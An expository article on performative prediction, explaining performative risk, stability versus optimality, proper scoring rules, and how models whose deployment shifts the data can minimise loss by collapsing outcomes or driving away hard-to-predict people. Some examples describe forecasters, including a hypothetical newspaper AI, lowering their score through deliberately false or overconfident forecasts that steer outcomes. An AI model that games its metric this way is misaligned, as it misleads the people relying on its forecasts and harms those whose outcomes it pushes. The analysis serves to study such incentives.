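# Degenerate performative optima: why minimising post-deployment risk can collapse the data onto a point mass

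## What is being minimised when a model changes its own data?

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the people or events they predict. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A navigation service that predicts a clear road sends drivers onto it until it fills up. After deployment, the data differ from those used to fit the model, partly because of the model itself.

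If developers judge the model by its error on data collected after deployment, that error can fall because the predictions improved or because the outcomes became easier to predict. A degenerate performative optimum is a model that achieves the lowest possible error mainly because deploying it removed the uncertainty, for example by making every outcome the same or by leaving only people whose outcomes are easy to predict. The phrase is not a standard term, but the ideas it draws on have exact definitions.

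*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true, provided the outcome responds continuously to it. If we plot the outcome against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, a continuous curve must meet the diagonal at some point, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. Machine learning researchers mostly left the problem alone until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) restated it in terms of risk minimisation.

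### Risk, with and without a response

In ordinary supervised learning each case z is a pair: some features x and an outcome y. A model with parameters θ turns the features into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores its error on that case. The risk of the model is its average loss over the distribution D that the cases come from:

Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D.

Training searches for the θ with the lowest risk. A common choice of loss is the squared difference between outcome and prediction. Among cases with the same features, the expected squared loss equals the variance of the outcome plus the square of the gap between the prediction and the true average. If it rains on 60% of days with a certain barometer reading, the best forecast for such a day is 0.6, and the expected loss is still 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The forecast doesn't affect the weather, so only the gap depends on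 θ, and no forecast can bring the expected loss below 0.24.

Perdomo and colleagues give up the fixed distribution. In its place they put a distribution map, D(θ), the rule that gives the distribution of cases produced by deploying the model with parameters θ. They then evaluate each model on the data that its own deployment brings about, and call the result its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ).

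The parameters still set the prediction, but they now also set the distribution over which the loss is averaged. Changing them can therefore change the lowest average loss achievable on the data.

The distribution map is deliberately abstract. It can describe loan applicants who change their features to improve their score from a model, for instance by closing a credit line. It can also describe cases where the features stay the same but the outcome changes, as when a school gives extra help to a pupil whom a model flags as likely to drop out. The map has no memory, so the same model always produces the same distribution, whatever came before it. The map also does not specify how long people take to react. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that traffic may settle within hours of a new navigation model, while borrowers may need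 years to adapt to a new lending model.

### Two ideas of a good model

With fixed data, the natural target is the model with the lowest risk, but there are two targets when the data respond to the model. A performative optimum has the lowest performative risk of all the available models. A performatively stable model is one for which no other model has a lower loss on the data it produces.

In practice, companies retrain their models repeatedly. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, fit a new model to that data, and deploy the new one. A stable model is a fixed point of this loop, because refitting on the data it produces returns the same model.

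A developer can check stability directly by gathering current data, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it beats the one in use. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is much harder to certify, because it requires comparison with models that nobody has deployed, each scored on data that nobody has seen. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it produces give no evidence against it even though a better model may exist. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024), Kabra and Patel think the word "stable" can mislead, and prefer the term "fixed points of retraining".

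### The coin model

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate both ideas with a biased coin, and the example is small enough to solve by hand. Each case has a single feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and an outcome Y, equal to 1 or 0. The probability that Y = 1 is

P(Y = 1 | X) = 1/2 + μX + εθX.

The constant μ, between 0 and 1/2, is the bias the coin would have without any model, and ε is how strongly the coin responds to the model. The model predicts 1/2 + θX, so θ is how far its forecast is from 1/2, and the loss is the squared error. Perdomo and colleagues require ε to be less than 1/2 − μ, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. Everything is symmetric in X, so the case X = 1 is enough.

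To find the stable point, suppose that a model with parameter φ is in use. The true probability at X = 1 is then 1/2 + μ + εφ. The best fit to those data matches it, which means setting the new parameter to μ + εφ. A stable model gets its own parameter back:

θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε).

If μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, retraining from θ = 0 produces 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and converges to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies any outcome whose average is α times a signal that the model cannot affect plus β times the model's own prediction. His example is watch time on a video platform, where the signal might be the quality of the video and the prediction matters because the platform promotes whatever it expects people to watch. Under squared loss, retraining follows the same recursion as in the coin example, and it converges to α/(1 − β) times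 the signal when β lies strictly between −1 and 1.

For the optimum, the response has to go into the objective before anyone minimises it. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, do this with the split into variance and squared gap. The variance of a 0-or-1 outcome with probability 1/2 + m is 1/4 − m², and here m = μ + εθ. The gap between the true probability and the prediction is μ + εθ − θ. Hence

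PR(θ) = 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² + (μ + εθ − θ)² = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The slope of this curve is −2μ + 2(1 − 2ε)θ. Setting it to zero gives

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

With the same numbers, the optimum is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, well above the stable point. The table compares four models in this setting. The second is the one a developer would fit to the baseline distribution, the data from before deployment.

| Model | θ | Prediction at X = 1 | True probability at X = 1 | Variance of outcome | Squared gap | Performative risk |
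|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even bet on every case | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| Best fit to baseline data | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.2331 | 0.0009 | 0.2340 |
| Stable point | 0.143 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.2296 | 0 | 0.2296 |
| Optimum | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.2194 | 0.0056 | 0.2250 |

The best-scoring model, in the last row, predicts 0.75 at X = 1, where the true probability is 0.675 even after counting the model's own influence. It is overconfident, as anyone who compared its forecasts with the outcomes would notice. It scores best because the overstatement moves the true probability further from 0.5, which reduces the variance of the outcome. Compared with the stable point, the lower variance reduces the risk by about 0.010, while the inaccuracy adds about 0.006.

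This trade is always available in the coin model when μ and ε are positive. At the stable point the squared gap is zero, its minimum, so a small step away barely increases it. The variance is still falling as θ rises, so a slightly exaggerated forecast always has lower risk than the accurate one. In this version of the model, the optimal forecast is well short of certainty. The next section covers whether a stronger response can reduce the variance to zero.

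A self-defeating forecast reverses this result. With ε = −0.3, a bolder forecast makes the outcome less lopsided, as with the drivers who crowd the road that looked clear. The stable point drops to 0.077 and the optimum to 0.0625. The optimal model predicts 0.5625 where the true probability is about 0.581. This understatement is optimal because a bolder forecast would move the true probability closer to 0.5, making the coin harder to predict.

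### Why neither property implies the other

The coin example shows that an optimum need not be stable. A developer who deployed θ = 0.25 and then refitted to the resulting data would get 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.175, and further retraining would move θ down towards the stable point, 0.143. That point is not optimal, though its risk in this example is less than 0.005 above the minimum.

An optimum can also exist where no stable point does. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a single number θ between 0 and 1. The outcome is always 0 if θ is at least one half, and always 1 if θ is smaller. The best fit to the resulting data is therefore 0 or 1, but never the θ that produced the data, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 for ever. The performative risk still has a minimum, at θ = 1/2.

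The gap between the two can be far larger than in the coin model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem in which the only stable model is the worst possible one. In a one-dimensional version, the data consist of the single value z = 0.75θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. When model φ is in use, the best response to its data is 0.75φ, so retraining shrinks the parameter towards 0. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so each step of retraining from any other starting point increases the risk.

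That loss is artificial and does not measure prediction error, so the example shows what the definitions permit but gives little evidence of how often it happens. But Perdomo and colleagues also show that when the loss curves strongly enough in θ and the data depend weakly enough on the model, every stable point lies close to every optimum. Miller and colleagues reply that in many settings the guaranteed distance is too large to be informative.

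Perdomo observes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) that predictions can match the outcomes they cause and still explain none of the variance in them, so stability is not a safe choice by default. A later section covers whether stability protects against collapse.

### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner have a way of writing performative risk that separates its two sources of improvement. Let φ be the model now in use, so that D(φ) is the current distribution, and let θ be a candidate to replace it. Then

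PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation is a tautology, since it adds and subtracts the same term, but it usefully splits performative risk into two parts. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the candidate's loss on current data, and lowering it is learning in the ordinary sense. The bracket is the change in the candidate's loss when the data shift from D(φ) to D(θ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "steering" for lowering performative risk through the bracket, where the model moves the data so that its loss is smaller.

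In the coin model the bracket equals −2εθ(θ − φ). Suppose the stable model, φ = 0.143, is in use and the developer is considering the optimum, θ = 0.25. On current data the candidate has a loss of 0.2411, against 0.2296 for the stable model, so a developer who tested it on existing records would reject it. Deploying the candidate shifts the data, which lowers its loss by 0.0161 to 0.2250. All of the improvement over the stable model comes from steering, since the learning term gets worse.

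The sizes of the two terms depend on the starting model φ, so the amount of steering is always relative to that model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect the possible gain from steering to a firm's performative power, the extent to which it can change the population's data through its choice of algorithm. A firm with no such power can only learn, while a platform whose rankings decide what millions of people see can also steer.

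The bracket is a difference of two losses, and it is negative whenever the new data suit the new model better, whatever caused the shift and whether or not anyone wanted it. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022), Kim and Perdomo make the related complaint that existing solution concepts do not address the tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering people towards good ones.

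Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues recast the coin model as a loan example. Y = 1 means that an applicant repays, and X divides applicants into a group with better prospects and a group with worse. Under the even-bet model, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second repay. Under the performative optimum, 67.5% and 32.5% do. Some people in the first group who would have defaulted now repay, and some in the second who would have repaid now default. Under squared loss these two changes are equally good, because each makes its group more predictable by the same amount.

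The measure can also penalise a desirable shift. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe school districts that predict each pupil's chance of graduating so that staff can help those at risk. If the system gives a pupil a low chance, and the pupil graduates because of the help that follows, the prediction counts as an error.

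## When is a collapsed population exactly the best solution?

In the coin model, the best forecast was well short of certainty because the coin responded only weakly to the forecast. When the response is stronger, the model with the lowest performative risk can be one whose deployment removes all uncertainty about the outcome.

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) discusses a video platform that predicts how long each viewer will watch each channel. The platform can steer by rewarding creators for consistent videos, which makes each video's popularity easier to predict. If we take this to a hypothetical extreme, the data can collapse in three ways.

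### Three kinds of collapse

In full collapse, the induced distribution is a point mass, meaning that it puts all its probability on a single combination of features and outcome. For example, every creator might make the same ten-minute video for the same kind of viewer, and every viewer might watch to the end. A model that always predicts a watch time of ten minutes would then always be right.

In conditional collapse, the features still vary, but they determine the outcome. Suppose viewers and videos vary as much as before, but everyone watches cooking videos to the end and closes everything else after one minute. The model then only has to identify the cooking videos to predict every outcome correctly.

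In population collapse, the people who are hard to predict disappear from the data, and those who remain behave as they always did. Suppose that half of the platform's viewers are regular in their habits and half are erratic. Even the best possible model has an expected squared error of 0.04 on a regular viewer and 0.25 on an erratic one. With both present, the risk is

0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.145.

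If a redesign drives the erratic viewers away, the risk falls by 72% to 0.04, even though the model predicts nobody better than before. More generally, if erratic viewers make up a share w of the audience, the risk is 0.04 + 0.21w, so every erratic viewer who leaves lowers it. Once they have all left, the model's predictions for erratic viewers no longer affect the risk.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe a similar incentive in traffic forecasting. If jams on Route A are hard to predict, a forecaster can gain by falsely announcing a terrible jam there. All the cars then take Route B, where traffic is easy to predict, and the false claim about Route A is never tested. In their numerical version, an event has probability 0.5 under the first option and 0.25 under the second, and the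 user picks whichever option has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the user to the first option, with an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 0.2 instead of 0.5 for the first option diverts the user to the second and lowers the expected squared error to about 0.19.

A milder form of this problem occurs in weather forecasting. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against comparing forecasters' scores across different sets of situations without great care, because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others. Comparing models by their performative risk is a comparison of this kind.

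### Splitting the risk in two

The earlier split of squared loss into a variance and a squared gap extends to any population. Let f(x) be the model's prediction for a case with features x. Let m(x) be the true average outcome among such cases after deployment, and v(x) the variance of the outcome among them. We can write the model's error as

Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)]

and square both sides. The cross term averages to zero, because Y − m(X) averages to zero among cases with the same features, while m(X) − f(X) is constant among them. What remains is

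PR(θ) = E[v(X)] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²], with X drawn from D(θ).

The performative risk is therefore the expected conditional variance of the outcome plus the squared prediction bias. All of f, m, v and the distribution of X depend on θ. Conditional collapse lowers the risk by shrinking v(x) to zero. Population collapse leaves v(x) unchanged and moves the distribution of X towards cases where v(x) is already small.

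Many models output a probability distribution rather than a single number, and developers usually choose a proper loss for them. A loss is proper if, whenever the forecast has no influence on the outcome, reporting the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The logarithmic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Both are strictly proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

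Write S(P, Q) for the expected loss of forecast P when the outcome follows the distribution Q. The entropy of Q, in the general sense used here, is the loss that remains when the forecast is perfect: H(Q) = S(Q, Q). The divergence is the extra loss from an imperfect forecast: d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − H(Q). Propriety means that the divergence is never negative. For a model that issues forecast P and thereby brings about Q,

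PR(θ) = H(Q) + d(P, Q).

If the model uses features, both terms are averages over the feature values that occur after deployment. Boeken and colleagues call these averages the performative entropy and the performative divergence.

With the Brier score, a forecast p and a true probability q give an entropy of q(1 − q) and a divergence of (p − q)², which are the variance and squared bias again. With the logarithmic loss, they are the Shannon entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) defines entropy for general loss functions as the loss of the best response to a known distribution. It also shows how to turn almost any decision problem into one with a proper loss and the same entropy, so the split covers much more than probability forecasts.

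### Why strictly proper losses favour certainty

The entropy of a strictly proper loss is strictly concave: a mixture of two different distributions always has a higher entropy than the average of their two entropies. Waghmare and Ziegel have a short proof. Let M be a mixture that puts weight λ on P and 1 − λ on Q. A forecaster who reports M when M is true has an expected loss of

H(M) = λS(M, P) + (1 − λ)S(M, Q).

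Because the loss is proper, S(M, P) is at least H(P) and S(M, Q) is at least H(Q). If the loss is strictly proper and P and Q differ, M differs from both, so both inequalities are strict.

Suppose that an event has probability 0.2 on some days and 0.8 on others, equally often. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds of day apart has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. For a forecaster who can't, the best report is always 0.5, which has an expected loss of 0.25.

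Any distribution over a finite list of outcomes is a mixture of point masses, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. If at least two outcomes have positive probability, strict concavity makes the distribution's entropy higher than the weighted average of the point masses' entropies, so at least one of those point masses has lower entropy than the distribution. The minimum over all distributions therefore occurs only at a point mass.

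Some point masses can be better than others. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that adding a function of the outcome alone to a loss doesn't change which forecast is best, but this is only true when the forecast can't affect the outcome. Suppose we add 0.5 to the Brier score whenever the event happens. The loss is still strictly proper, but its entropy becomes q(1 − q) + 0.5q, which is 0 when the event is impossible, 0.36 when its probability is 0.3, and 0.5 when it is certain. Making the event certain is now worse than leaving its probability at 0.3, though the minimum is still at a point mass, where the event never happens.

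For continuous outcomes, the logarithmic loss of a density forecast has no lower bound, because a density can be arbitrarily high over a narrow enough range. Each halving of a normal distribution's standard deviation lowers its entropy by about 0.69. A model that could keep narrowing the outcomes while forecasting them correctly could therefore lower its risk without limit and would never reach an optimum. The continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use for quantities such as rainfall, avoids this problem because its entropy is zero at a point mass and positive for every other distribution.

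Could a developer choose a strictly proper loss with no such preference for certainty? A theorem by Gneiting and Raftery rules this out. They work with rewards instead of losses, and they prove that, under mild regularity conditions, a score is strictly proper if and only if it comes from a strictly convex function. Turned round for losses, the function is strictly concave, and it is the entropy. For a yes-or-no event, we can draw any smooth, strictly concave curve H between 0 and 1 and read off a strictly proper loss. The loss for a forecast p is

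H(p) + (1 − p)H′(p) if the event happens, and
H(p) − pH′(p) if it does not,

where H′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. Starting from H(p) = p(1 − p), these work out to (1 − p)² and p², which is the Brier score.

The expected loss from forecasting p is the height, at the true probability q, of the line tangent to the curve at p. A concave curve never rises above its tangents, so if q is fixed, the lowest possible expected loss is the height of the curve at q, and the forecaster achieves it by reporting p = q. But if the forecast also moves q, the forecaster gains by moving it to where the curve is lowest, which is always at one of the ends.

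Removing the preference for certainty would require flattening the curve. But a straight line is its own tangent everywhere, so the loss would be the same for every forecast. The curvature that rewards honest forecasts when the outcome is fixed also favours certainty when the forecast can affect the outcome.

A loss can favour certainty without being strictly proper. One example is the error rate, which counts how often the outcome with the higher predicted probability fails to happen. It is proper but not strictly proper. For a yes-or-no event with probability q, its entropy is the smaller of q and 1 − q, which is zero only when q is 0 or 1.

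### The conditions for exact collapse

Favouring certainty is not the same as reaching it. A performative optimum with exactly zero risk follows from three conditions:

1. The loss measures only how well the prediction matches the outcome. It is zero for a perfect match, whichever outcome occurs, and never negative.
2. At least one available model, once deployed, makes the outcome certain given the features.
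3. That same model predicts the outcome it makes certain.

Such a model has zero risk, so no model can do better. The converse also holds under squared loss or the Brier score. Neither the entropy nor the divergence can be negative, so zero risk requires both to be zero. The outcome must then be certain for essentially every case, and the forecast must be correct.

A model can have zero risk without having caused the outcome to be certain. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses almost perfectly without affecting them. To tell whether a low risk comes from collapse, we have to compare the induced data with a baseline distribution.

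#### A loss that measures more than accuracy

Kim and Perdomo's *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* allows a loss that ignores the prediction and only rewards outcomes of y = 1. Under that loss, a population where everyone is certain to have y = 0 has the worst possible score, however well a model predicts it. The optimum may still be a point mass, but it would be at y = 1, and certainty itself would have no value.

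In the video platform example, a smaller addition can change the answer. Suppose the platform averages its loss over its original audience, counting a loss of c for each viewer who leaves. Keeping everyone gives an average loss of 0.145, as before. Driving away the erratic half gives 0.02 + 0.5c, which is lower only if c is below 0.25, the error an erratic viewer would have caused by staying.

#### A population that no model can make certain

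If no available model can make the outcome certain, neither the entropy nor the risk can reach zero. Making it certain can require a lot of performative power, which Hardt and colleagues measure as the largest average change in people's data that any of the firm's available actions can cause. If an event currently has a probability of 0.6, making it certain means changing the outcome in at least 40% of cases. A firm whose actions can change at most 30% of outcomes can't do that, whatever loss it minimises.

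Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which the influence is strong but falls short of certainty. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual probability of a run is then

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

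Suppose that three forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are self-fulfilling, meaning each is correct once its own effect is counted. Their Brier losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the middle one is not the best. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for strictly proper scores, the best self-fulfilling forecast is never a mixture of other self-fulfilling forecasts. With only two outcomes, it must be the highest or lowest self-fulfilling forecast.

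The newspaper's AI can do even better if its forecast doesn't have to be correct. If it announces that a run is certain, the actual probability of a run rises to 0.946, still short of certainty, and the expected Brier loss is 0.054, the lowest that any forecast can achieve here.

#### A certain outcome that the model gets wrong

In the earlier example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 for any forecast θ of at least one half and 1 for any lower one. Every model therefore produces a point mass, with zero entropy. But the squared error is θ² for forecasts of one half or more and (1 − θ)² for lower ones, so it is never below 0.25. The best forecast, 0.5, has the same expected error as it would for a fair coin, so making the outcome certain does not by itself reduce the risk.

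### The coin model with a stronger response

The coin model can meet all three conditions if its response is strong enough. The probability of Y = 1 is 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the prediction is 1/2 + θX. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.8. We restrict θ to values between −1/2 and 1/2 so that both the probabilities and the predictions stay between 0 and 1.

At θ = 1/2, the probability of Y = 1 is

1/2 + 0.1X + 0.4X = 1/2 + X/2,

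which equals 1 when X = 1 and 0 when X = −1. The prediction is also 1/2 + X/2. The outcome is certain, the model predicts it exactly, and the performative risk is 0.

| θ | Prediction at X = 1 | True probability at X = 1 | Variance of outcome | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2400 | 0.0100 | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.2176 | 0.0064 | 0.2240 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.1600 | 0.0025 | 0.1625 |
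| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.0736 | 0.0004 | 0.0740 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower variance accounts for 0.24 of the total fall of 0.25, and greater accuracy for only 0.01. The collapse is conditional rather than full, because X still takes both of its values. In the loan version by Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, every applicant in the group with better prospects would repay and every applicant in the other would default.

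These values lie outside the range that Perdomo and colleagues allow. They let θ run from 0 to 1 and, when μ = 0.1, limit ε to 0.4, half the value used here. That limit keeps 1/2 + μ + ε, the highest possible probability at X = 1, below 1, so their example can show steering but not exact collapse, which requires zero uncertainty.

The earlier formula, θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), also fails to give the optimum here. With these numbers it gives about −0.17, which is the worst model. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.2θ − 0.6θ², and because the coefficient of θ² is negative, the risk is highest where the slope is zero and lowest at an end of the allowed range. The risk is 0.2 at θ = −1/2 and 0 at θ = 1/2, so the optimum is θ = 1/2.

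### How the model class changes what has to collapse

So far we have assumed that the model can predict any outcome its features determine. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that machine learning doesn't make this assumption, since the available models may be unable to express the best prediction. When the models are limited, the loss can reach zero only if the outcome follows a pattern simple enough for one of them to express.

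The simplest case is a model that must output the same number c for everyone. Its risk is

Var(Y) + (E[Y] − c)²,

where Var(Y) is the variance of the outcome over the whole population. This includes differences between groups as well as uncertainty within them. In the collapsed coin model, half of the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best constant is 0.5 and its loss is 0.25, even though X determines every outcome. A constant predictor can have zero loss only if everyone has the same outcome. People's features may still differ, but the differences can no longer matter to what happens to them.

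Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define a quantity that extends this to other losses: the entropy of the outcome when the forecaster doesn't know X, minus the average entropy when the forecaster does. This difference is the extra loss from being unable to use X. For a strictly proper loss, it is positive unless the outcome is independent of X, so a model that can't use X can eliminate it only by making them independent.

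A model that is more flexible than a constant but not fully flexible may reach zero loss only if some people leave, even when those people are perfectly predictable. Suppose that X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and that the outcome is 1 when X = 0 and 0 otherwise. A model with a separate prediction for each value of X has zero loss. A straight line can't go up and then down, so the best linear model predicts 1/3 for everyone, with a mean squared error of about 0.22. If deploying a linear model drives away everyone with X = 1, the two remaining groups lie exactly on the line 1 + X, and a model that predicts 1 + X has zero loss.

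However, a richer class of models is not necessarily safer. If it contains all the simpler models, its lowest performative risk can't be higher than theirs, and it gives the firm more ways to influence people. In a model where people change their features to get better predictions, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power when it can personalise its decisions. A platform that can make a separate prediction for each person can reach zero loss if each person becomes consistent, whereas one that must make the same prediction for everybody needs them all to behave alike.

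## Which population responses produce collapse, and how far does it go?

Deployment removes all uncertainty only if people's responses make outcomes certain. A strong response is not enough, because people can react sharply to a forecast and stay just as hard to predict.

There is little evidence about how real populations respond. To record a distribution map, a firm would have to deploy many models and collect data under each. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that this could be very expensive or even unethical, and they know of no dataset built this way. Researchers usually assume a mathematical form for the response and often add it to a real dataset, such as loan records. Their results show what each form implies, but not how common it is in real populations.

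### Moving the mean and shrinking the spread

The simplest response is a location family, in which every baseline outcome shifts by the same amount, and that amount depends on the model. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an election's final margin depends on past polls and chance, but a forecast of a large margin can also shift the result by persuading people not to vote.

The shift can widen or narrow the gap between the forecast and the average outcome, but it can't change the variance due to chance. If chance alone gives the margin a standard deviation of 3 points, no forecast can have an expected squared error below 9, even if forecasts move the result by 20 points.

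In a location-scale family, the model can stretch or compress the outcomes as well as shift them. If an available model compresses them to a single value, the noise disappears.

Suppose that an industry association publishes a forecast θ, between 0 and 1, of the percentage by which its members will raise their prices. The actual price rises, y, follow a normal distribution:

y ~ N(aθ, σ²(1 − θ)²).

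Here a is how closely the average price rise follows the forecast, and σ is the standard deviation when the forecast is 0. Higher forecasts attract more attention, so firms' price rises bunch together, and at θ = 1 they are all the same. The average outcome is aθ and the prediction is θ, so the gap between them is (1 − a)θ. Adding the variance to the squared gap gives

PR(θ) = σ²(1 − θ)² + (1 − a)²θ².

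The slope is −2σ²(1 − θ) + 2(1 − a)²θ, and setting it to zero gives the optimum:

θ = σ²/(σ² + (1 − a)²).

The table shows the optimum for several values of a when σ = 1.

| a | Optimal forecast | Average outcome | Variance of outcome | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
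| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.308 | −0.154 | 0.479 | 0.213 | 0.692 |

When a = 1, the average follows the forecast exactly, and the optimum is a full collapse with zero risk. Every firm raises its prices by 1%, as predicted.

When a = 0.5, the collapse is partial. The association forecasts a rise of 0.8%, but the average rise is only 0.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A forecast of 0 would match the average rise, but the variance would be 1. Raising the forecast to 0.8 removes 96% of that variance and adds only 0.16 to the squared gap between the forecast and the average rise. When a = 0, the forecast has no effect on the average, but the optimal forecast still removes three quarters of the variance.

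If the forecast moved the average but left the standard deviation at 1, the risk would be 1 + (1 − a)²θ². It could never fall below 1, and unless a = 1, the best forecast would be 0, which would match the actual average.

The extent of the collapse also depends on how noisy the population was initially. If a = 0.5 and σ rises from 1 to 2, the optimal forecast rises from 0.8 to 0.94, and the standard deviation at the optimum falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. The noisier population ends up more uniform because there is more variance to remove and the penalty for a wrong average is the same. The lowest risk never exceeds (1 − a)², however large σ is, because the association can always forecast 1 and accept a known error of 1 − a.

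Some response models prevent the data from collapsing completely to a single value. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) assumes an invertible response, meaning that each changed case corresponds to exactly one original case. Data with any spread then can't become a point mass, because different cases can't become identical. In the price example, the response is invertible for every θ below 1. If a = 1 and the association can only choose forecasts below 1, a forecast of 0.99 leaves a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.999 leaves 0.001. The risk approaches zero without reaching it, so no forecast is optimal, but the cases can still become almost identical.

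Miller and colleagues use two examples of scale families to compare stability with optimality, and the examples also show how collapse can be complete or partial. In one, the outcome follows an exponential distribution with mean θx, where x is a positive feature, and the model predicts θx. Every prediction is correct on average, but the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean, so the expected squared error is θ²x². The only optimum is θ = 0, where the outcome is always 0. If the outcome were the time pupils spend studying, the optimal model would predict that no pupil studies, and deploying it would make that prediction true.

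In the other example, the outcome has a fixed mean μ and a standard deviation of εθ, where θ is the forecast. Forecasting 0 removes all the noise but is wrong by μ, so the optimum is a compromise, θ = μ/(1 + ε²). With μ = 1 and ε = 3, the accurate forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 9. The optimal forecast is 0.1, which cuts the variance by 99%, to 0.09, but is too low by 0.9. Its expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9.

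### Responses that change the features

In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better decision, but the outcome the model predicts stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who all shift their adjustable features by the same amount in response to a bank's model. A flexible enough model can correct for this shift, leaving the applicants as predictable as before.

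Often only some people have a reason to change. Cyffers and colleagues study a classifier with a favoured class, such as applicants who will repay, and an unfavoured one. Only the unfavoured class shifts, by an amount that depends on the model. The two classes become harder to tell apart if it shifts towards the favoured class, and easier if it shifts away. It might shift away if pupils whom a model expects to fail stop attending lessons, so that attendance becomes a better sign of who will fail.

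This second kind of shift can cause a conditional collapse even though the spread within each class never changes. Suppose two equally common classes have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier is wrong about 31% of the time when their averages are 1 apart, and about 2% of the time when they are 4 apart. If the scores have a limited range, the classes can separate completely. For example, if one class has scores between 0 and 2 and the other between 1 and 3, moving the lower class down by 1 removes the overlap, and the score then determines the class. So a location shift protects against collapse when it applies to the outcome, but not necessarily when it applies to the features of one class.

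Kehrenberg and colleagues describe another response, in which each rejected loan applicant copies some features of another applicant chosen at random. The share of each type of applicant is then multiplied by 1 − g + C, where g is the rejection rate for that type and C is the overall rejection rate.

Suppose half of the applicants have regular incomes and half have erratic ones, with expected errors of 0.04 and 0.25, the same as for the regular and erratic viewers earlier. The bank rejects everyone with an erratic income, so C = 0.5. The erratic share falls from 50% to 25% rather than to zero, because half of the applicants whom the rejected ones copy also have erratic incomes.

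The effect on the risk depends on whether the outcome changes along with the features. If the applicants who copy a regular income also become as predictable as people who have one, the average error falls from 0.145 to about 0.093, a partial population collapse. If they only look regular and default as often as before, they make the regular-looking group harder to predict, and the population as a whole can become less predictable. If regular applicants default about 4% of the time and erratic ones 50%, the lowest possible average error rises to 0.18.

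### Yes-or-no outcomes

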